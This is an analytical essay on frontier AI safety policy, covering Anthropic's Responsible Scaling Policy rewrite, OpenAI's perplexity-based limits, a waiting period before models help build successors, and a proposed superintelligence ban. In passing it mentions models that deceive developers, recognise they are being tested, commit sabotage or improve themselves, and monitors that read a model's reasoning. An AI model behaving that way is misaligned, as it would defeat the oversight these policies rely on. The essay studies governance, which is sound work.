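Supporters can reply that the developer is in the best position to reduce the uncertainty. If better tests would let a company drop an expensive safeguard, it has a reason to pay for them, and Google DeepMind's work on Deep Think shows that a company can resolve the doubt. Supporters can also argue that the case for acting depends on the size of the possible harm and the cost of the safeguard, as well as on the evidence. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to do severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".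 This argument seems right for a filter on biological questions, but it would be much less convincing as a reason to halt all development because a quiz had become too easy for the models.

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris, whose organization Redwood Research designs tests of AI safeguards, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was largely right about biology. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a leading model without being able to say it was clearly below the threshold. Transformer took his prediction to mean that models would be able to do dangerous things, but the companies' tests did not establish this.

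Inability arguments lasted longer in other areas. OpenAI still placed ChatGPT Agent below its High threshold for cyberattacks, and in November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical levels.

By early 2026, the argument that AI models could not automate AI research had become weak. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests for this ability, so they no longer helped to rule it out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. Asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

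Anthropic then contacted the five who had not ruled it out. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final count as zero out of 16. The company described no similar follow-up with the other 11. Rechecking only the answers that might trigger safeguards tends to reduce the number of such answers, even if everyone is honest. Under a rule that requires the developer to show that a model lacks a capability, five doubtful answers out of 16 were arguably a reason to act.

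Once a company can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, it has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model from doing so. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer in early 2025 that the industry was "not at all" ready for this. Companies now make such arguments routinely. When Google DeepMind presented Gemini 4 Argon, for example, it described its safeguards, including monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop it mid-task.

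### The developer as judge

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had wide discretion to decide whether the company had shown that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the long virology tasks. Both scores fell between the thresholds for reassurance and alarm, where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. The company judged the model safe enough for its ordinary safeguards, partly because its uplift in the planning trial was only 1.70. This was probably reasonable, but stricter decision-makers could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results.

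Other companies had less evidence on whether their models were safe. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. In principle, a precautionary trigger penalizes a company that skips the hard tests, because the company then cannot show that its model is safe, but no outside authority made the companies apply the rule that way.

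The developer can also change the rule. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier policy.

Vague standards make the problem worse. AI Lab Watch's reviewer called a claim to meet OpenAI's security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the company's 2026 rules, objects that a new threshold covers models whose ability to undermine human control "cannot be ruled out" without making clear which tests would decide this. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the complaint that humanity is relying on "the good graces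 of AI companies".

Outside testing is a partial answer. OpenAI gave American and British government testers early access to ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic shares its complete weapons assessment with outside partners. Putting the burden of proof on the company also helps critics, because they need to find only one serious gap in its safety case, such as an attack route that nobody tested. Proving that the model is dangerous would take far more access, and perhaps an experiment that nobody should run. But finding a gap changes little unless someone outside the company has the power to reject its case.

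### When safeguards are affordable

Precaution was a fairly small burden in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid for extra computing, staff and security, and annoyed some legitimate users, but all three still released their models.

Acting at higher thresholds could be much more burdensome. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic's 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security against theft by governments. If the company could not provide the required safeguards or an adequate temporary substitute, it would have to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training comparable ones. Anthropic thought such restrictions "should rarely be necessary". That is plausible when a filter is a sufficient safeguard, but the 2025 releases did not test whether it holds when the required safeguards are harder to provide.

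Developers of open-weight models face the problem sooner, because users can remove the safeguards. A precautionary trigger could effectively ban these developers from publishing their models because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

Supporters reply that starting early makes precautions less burdensome. Anthropic said it wanted to refine its protections before it needed them, and reported far fewer false alarms in the production version of its classifiers than in the research version. This helps when a working safeguard already exists. If nobody knows how to build one, the company must either stop or accept the risk, which gives it a much stronger reason to decide that its tests rule out the danger.

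## The case for drawing the line earlier, on a general measure of AI progress

By the time a company's tests can no longer rule out a danger, it may be too late to develop a safeguard against it. Some people would therefore draw the line earlier, based on a measure of general AI progress. They argue that testers look only for dangers people have already thought of, and that large advances keep bringing unexpected abilities.

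A general measure can also be taken sooner. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts and track the model's prediction errors during the run. Most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished or nearly finished model. By then the developer has weights to protect and has already paid for a model that it might have to give up.

### Training compute

The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

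The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may argue that its model is an exception. Crossing the line does not by itself stop training or release.

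Two American proposals attach other consequences to the same threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal rules would cover developers that train models above it and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These developers would have to publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator, and a government agency could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be enough to put a model under a development pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

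Training compute is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. Suppose new training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A year after a model was trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a developer could match it with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> and fall below the rule's threshold. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, so it would eventually switch to capability thresholds. The Sanders and Casar bill would have a new federal department adjust the compute threshold every year. Both approaches depend on someone first noticing that smaller models have become as capable as larger ones were.

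Effective compute is meant to correct for this. Researchers can estimate it by working out how much computation an older method would have needed to predict text equally well. OpenAI now wants to use prediction quality directly.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure he favors, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. For example, if a model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another:

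Average loss = (−ln 0.5 − ln 0.125) / 2 = (0.693 + 2.079) / 2 = 1.386

Perplexity = e<sup>1.386</sup> = 4

A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI publishes the average loss itself under the name log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss. OpenAI reports scores on its own internal code.

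Pachocki argues that a model acquires its underlying abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict a very large body of text. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring those abilities out. He matches scores to the abilities that OpenAI observed:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
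| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects but cannot name |

The mathematical results came suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see a similar jump as soon as 2027. Better models would then find ways to train even better ones, and he doubts that monitoring and alignment research would keep up. The evidence for such a loop was still limited when he wrote. He attributed most of OpenAI's steep progress in 2026 to long-term investment in research and computing, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest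 models.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects current auditing methods to become less reliable and models to recognize more often that they are being tested. After reaching the milestone, developers could continue to the next limit. Pachocki also wants them to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to look for flaws in each one's safety case, by the time anyone first uses it.

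A red line based on a general measure of AI progress is an if-then commitment whose trigger does not name a specific danger. That is useful when nobody knows what the next dangerous ability will be, but it also makes the right safeguard harder to choose. For example, a better monitor might catch a model that was deceiving its developers, but it would do little about a thief who had stolen the model's weights.

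OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in a statement on November 30. It proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and it complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

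OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but perplexity does not measure how far a model is ahead of people. Comparing a model's perplexity with a human's would not help much either, because language models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago. A limit set relative to human intelligence therefore needs some other measurement.

The proposal also does not set a specific limit. Pachocki expects new abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not say the limit should be there, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no date. Reuters found that the proposal does not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until developers settle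 these points, the agreement has no definite terms for a company to break.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki acknowledges that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens usually have a higher loss. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, they will report average losses of 0.8 and 1.0 per token. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is about as large as the gap between its recent models and GPT-3.5. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens fixes this, and both models then score 0.29 bits per byte.

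The blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that correction when he published a score for Microsoft's MAI-2 base model. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman could compare the two directly because Microsoft divides text the same way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

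Other companies would need a shared test that measured their models fairly. A company that wanted to keep training would also have a reason to cheat by getting a worse score, which it could probably do by training on less text of the kind in the test.

A bigger problem, which Pachocki concedes, is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in those years came after pretraining. During that period, OpenAI placed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in its High category for biology. A perplexity limit set in 2023 a little beyond GPT-4's level could have missed both.

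In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki recalls results from mid-2023 that convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. If a limit on pretraining had been in force, the company could have put more effort into reasoning and kept improving its models without exceeding the limit.

Perplexity has become more informative since GPT-5.3, because pretraining is improving quickly again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may be a measurement artifact. The blogger doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data for the test.

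Even an accurate score would not show where to put the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says much the same about OpenAI's own results. This unpredictability strengthens the argument against relying on tests for known dangers, but it also means nobody can explain why the limit should be 0.70 instead of 0.74.

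The loss also has a floor somewhere above zero, because text is never completely predictable, but nobody knows where that floor is. If it were 0.6 on OpenAI's test, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of the remainder. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow a bigger jump in ability each time.

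### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's statement. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. He also wants a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules that stop companies from advancing their models faster than their safeguards.

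Under the speed limit, a company would legally have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new and significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. He said AI could not yet do this but might be able to "in the near future". The wait would also give human researchers time to study each model before it helps develop another.

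How much this would slow development depends on how often new models arrive and how much they speed up research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and each one doubles the speed of research compared with its predecessor. Without a wait, the new model does the equivalent of 240 days of research at the old speed before the next one is ready. If the company has to use the old model for part of that time, the total falls:

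| Waiting period | Research in 120 days, in days at the old speed | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 240 | None |
| 14 days | 226 | 6% |
| 60 days | 180 | 25% |
| 90 days | 150 | 38% |

The same wait has a larger effect when models arrive faster, which is probably the best argument for the rule. If the company finished a model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would keep each one from working on its immediate successor. When models arrive more slowly, research still speeds up with every generation. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said they would still allow a dramatic acceleration.

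Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work if it has found internal use safe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

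The exception will be hard to police, because a model that finds errors in training code may make the next system both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic decides for itself which research is exempt. Independent evaluators inside the company could check those decisions if they had enough access, but thezvi says AI companies have not fully provided the employee-like access they promised.

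Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The company moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and it will wait longer if its progress is unsatisfactory in January. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company may give up some of its lead for safety, but Anthropic chose the dates and will decide when it is ready to resume.

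Amodei's remaining principle would take part of that decision away from companies. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if it reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. To stop a training run in time, they would have to test partly trained versions or forecast what the finished model could do. Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity as the measure, but the blogger who criticized the access for evaluators also faults the company for not naming a specific test.

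Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think such case-by-case decisions will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with government approval. Their criticism applies more to the tests and thresholds than to the waiting period, which does not require anyone to identify a danger.

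Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have done none of what the essay describes. His doubt is a reason to watch Anthropic's lobbying, but it does not weaken the argument for a wait.

### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that people could not control. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would apply to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

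The summary also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach human-level performance. This partly addresses the elicitation gap, since a company could not rely on a low test score if a simple change would raise it.

But the definition is hard to apply. Current models already match people on many tasks, so a broad reading might cover products now on sale. The sponsors' press release for the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses a narrower definition: a system that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains". Regulators would still have to decide which domains count and how to test them. They might also learn that a system was superintelligent only after someone had built it. The new department's duties would include supervising the destruction of any such system.

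The bill's early protection comes from the pause on development. Until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, companies would be barred from training, modifying or fine-tuning models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or deploying unreleased ones. As The Standard describes it, the pause could stop a company from retraining an existing model to fix a safety fault. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

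Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar has said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement. Casar wants to halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans, whereas Amodei would allow a new model to help build its successor after a wait.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. His concern about authoritarian states is strongest against a pause in the United States alone. The bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, but its domestic pause would not wait for other countries to agree. The bill went to committees in both chambers of Congress, and its prospects are poor for now because the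 Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models.

### Combining general measures with other tests

Defenders of general measures expect to need more than one number. Pachocki would combine perplexity with "other measurements", and OpenAI says it should be used "alongside other evaluations". Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. The blogger thezvi thinks comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones would be enough at first, which avoids most of the problems caused by different tokens and test data.

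If a company has to act when either perplexity or a capability test crosses its line, the tests can catch gains from reasoning that perplexity misses, but there will be more false alarms. If the company has to act only when both cross, a model like GPT-5 could reach a dangerous level in biology and the company would not have to respond until perplexity crossed its line too. OpenAI has not said which rule it wants.

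A company could also use the general measure to decide when to test a model, and use the test results to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's 2025 policy used effective compute in this way. A false alarm then leads only to some extra testing, so the company can draw the line early. But this arrangement protects much less against abilities that nobody knows how to test for. If those are the main worry, crossing the general line has to trigger a safeguard or a halt even when the tests find no danger.

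## The case for judging overall risk instead of fixing lines

A fixed line works only if someone declares that a model has crossed it, and the company making that decision is usually the one that would then have to slow down. Anthropic came to think that this arrangement was distorting its judgment. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, still lists capability thresholds, but it no longer implies that the company will pause if the matching safeguards are not ready. Instead, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models every few months and decides whether to continue.

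Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer described the standard if-then commitment, led the rewrite. He has worked at Anthropic full time since January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published the same day as the new policy.

### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Karnofsky worried most about two thresholds in the previous policy, one for helping state weapons programs and the other for dramatically accelerating AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood both to require security against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought their models might well reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defenses in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar to a pause.

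Declaring either line crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account helps to justify a change he had wanted for a year, but the account fits what happened with Claude Opus 4.6, when the company rechecked only the survey answers that might have triggered a threshold. Crossing that threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. If there was pressure even there, it was probably much greater where crossing a line meant a pause.

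Safeguards for future models were also hard to specify. In 2023, Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as models improved. Announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites a finding by RAND, a research organization, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

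Karnofsky concludes that a public target changes a company's behavior most when it is ambitious but achievable. His best example is the work on blocking weapons advice, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. The policy gave those teams a shared goal that leadership visibly supported. For the higher levels, staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline did not arrive.

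Karnofsky also argues that one company's pause does little if others continue. According to the new policy, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky doubts that this is a standard coordination problem, in which every company would stop if it trusted the others to do the same. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

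Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would work as an alarm. There would probably be a long period when Anthropic could neither rule out a danger nor convince anyone else of it, which the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". A pause during that period might look like a false alarm. He accepts that pausing unilaterally could be right in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

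These arguments are much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one. Anthropic later delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. The Straits Times reports that it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. A policy could have promised a fixed-length delay at each threshold, which would have limited both the commercial damage and the temptation to deny that a model had crossed one.

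### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The idea of judging risk directly is older than Anthropic's rewrite. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. One risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points. Aviation regulators already set such limits for equipment failures that could destroy an airliner.

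Koessler and her colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, since a risk threshold deals directly with the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. A model that would add one point without safeguards just meets this limit if its safeguards stop nine attempts out of ten. A less capable model with no safeguards might add 0.3 points and fail. A capability threshold could easily rank the two models the other way, because it depends only on what each model can do.

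But capability thresholds are easier to measure. Testers can find out whether a model solves a laboratory problem, whereas an estimate of yearly risk also has to account for attackers and other defenses. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommended that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to work out which abilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds for its decisions. They thought risk estimates should influence decisions more directly if they became more reliable, and that regulators had more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

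Anthropic has moved toward judging risk directly, but it has not set the numerical limit that was supposed to come first. It grades risks in words such as "low" and "very low", and asks whether a model's benefits justify them. Outsiders can dispute a grade, but without a stated limit they cannot show that the company has exceeded it.

### What replaced the old structure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. By July, the two sets of measures were roughly these, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

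| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant help with known kinds of biological or chemical weapons for people with basic training | Keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe much likelier |
| Ability to replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded, expert attackers |
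| AI systems trusted with enough access to commit serious sabotage | Describe their abilities, behavior and monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that they will not commit such sabotage |
| Automated or dramatically faster AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that holds against states, the company's own staff and the AI systems themselves |

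By Anthropic's own account, the right-hand column contains most of what would make advanced AI safe, but the company says it cannot commit to following it alone. It will do so when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research group, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker ones and tightens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

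Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap to drive its own work. The roadmap is a list of dated goals that the company calls public but not binding. One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. This gives some support to Karnofsky's belief in achievable targets. But Anthropic set the goal, wrote the test and graded the result, so an early finish could also mean the target was too easy.

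The other main addition is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic explains how a model's abilities, the ways it might cause harm and its safeguards fit together, and judges the overall risk. The report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significant extra risk. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

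Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The April 2 version made explicit that the company remained free to pause, and a second April version let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. The original wording covered significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new wording also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but it requires more capability, because the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists.

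The research threshold changed too. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways: its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that plausibly results in large part from automation. In the company's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make nine times the effective compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

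9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic now compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The company was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had causes other than AI, so this baseline is probably faster than the old one and harder to double. The change is reasonable because the threshold is meant to detect acceleration caused by AI, but it probably moved the line further away while Anthropic was approaching it.

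### The first Risk Reports

The first report, in February 2026, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR reviewed that part with access to additional private material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it added an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

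Anthropic later found a more concrete mistake. Contractors who rated its models' answers had been using the models without the filters against biological weapons advice, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had not considered the platforms these contractors used. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low. It also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including the advanced Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work.

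This is a good argument for assessing overall risk, because a test of what the models could do would not have revealed the missing filters. It is also a reason to distrust the ratings, because nobody outside the company could have known in February that the published one was too low.

The blogger thezvi welcomed much of the August report but found it odd that the core threats still excluded cyberattacks. That exclusion is hard to defend in a summer when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The blogger also notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review.

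METR did review the August section on automated research, this time as part of a much deeper investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

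thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's broader investigation estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold looked already crossed. With this much uncertainty, a rule that does nothing at 1.97 times the earlier rate but requires a pause at 2.00 makes the outcome depend largely on who does the calculation.

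On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found the statement in an amended prospectus for the company's share sale but found no separate announcement. The 2025 policy could have forced a pause at this point, but the new one allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met and continue while it was "evaluating the implications".

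The declaration supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more candid when candor does it less harm. But outside scrutiny and securities law may have influenced the statement as much as the new policy did. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus.

### Lines that move when a company reaches them

The critics mainly complain that Anthropic let people rely on a promise and withdrew it as it was about to matter. The old policy described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. One critic, replying to Karnofsky's post, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed his objection that no AI company could achieve security against state-backed hackers in time. Karnofsky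 now agrees with that objection, which makes the earlier assurances look worse.

The timing strengthens the complaint. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic was still applying its entry-level researcher threshold to Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. Some of the duty attached to it remained, because Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its more advanced models. But people who had been watching the threshold could no longer see when a model crossed it.

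*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, proposes countering this kind of drift by having developers act as though they had written their commitments several years ago and adopt the safeguards they would have promised then. This is meant to recover the judgment people had before they grew used to each new ability and had a financial stake in the decision. It is a useful check on a company that keeps finding reasons to wait. It would be less reliable as a binding rule, because people would disagree about what their earlier selves would have written, and some old fears turned out to be mistaken. A dated public policy avoids the first problem, since anyone can compare the new text with the old.

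Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says the policy always allowed revisions and, from its second version, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach a threshold. He also says that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what. When critics quoted his 2024 primer's promise to delay development "if needed", he answered that the same work discussed escape clauses and that he had always counted on regulation to enforce such commitments.

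He answers the charge that a company can now change its rules whenever it likes by saying that this revision took a year of hard work. That shows the process is slow, but outsiders still have no way to stop a revision, and the company that benefits from a weaker rule still decides whether to adopt it. Amodei's latest essay has the same limitation. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

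Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought a real pause likely. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models. They preferred an open admission. Even so, they think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They expect that if Anthropic called the risk too high in a report and then defended the release, this would attract much less attention than breaking a promise to pause.

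They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the added transparency. Other companies had weakened their pause promises by July, although this does not show that Anthropic's example caused them to.

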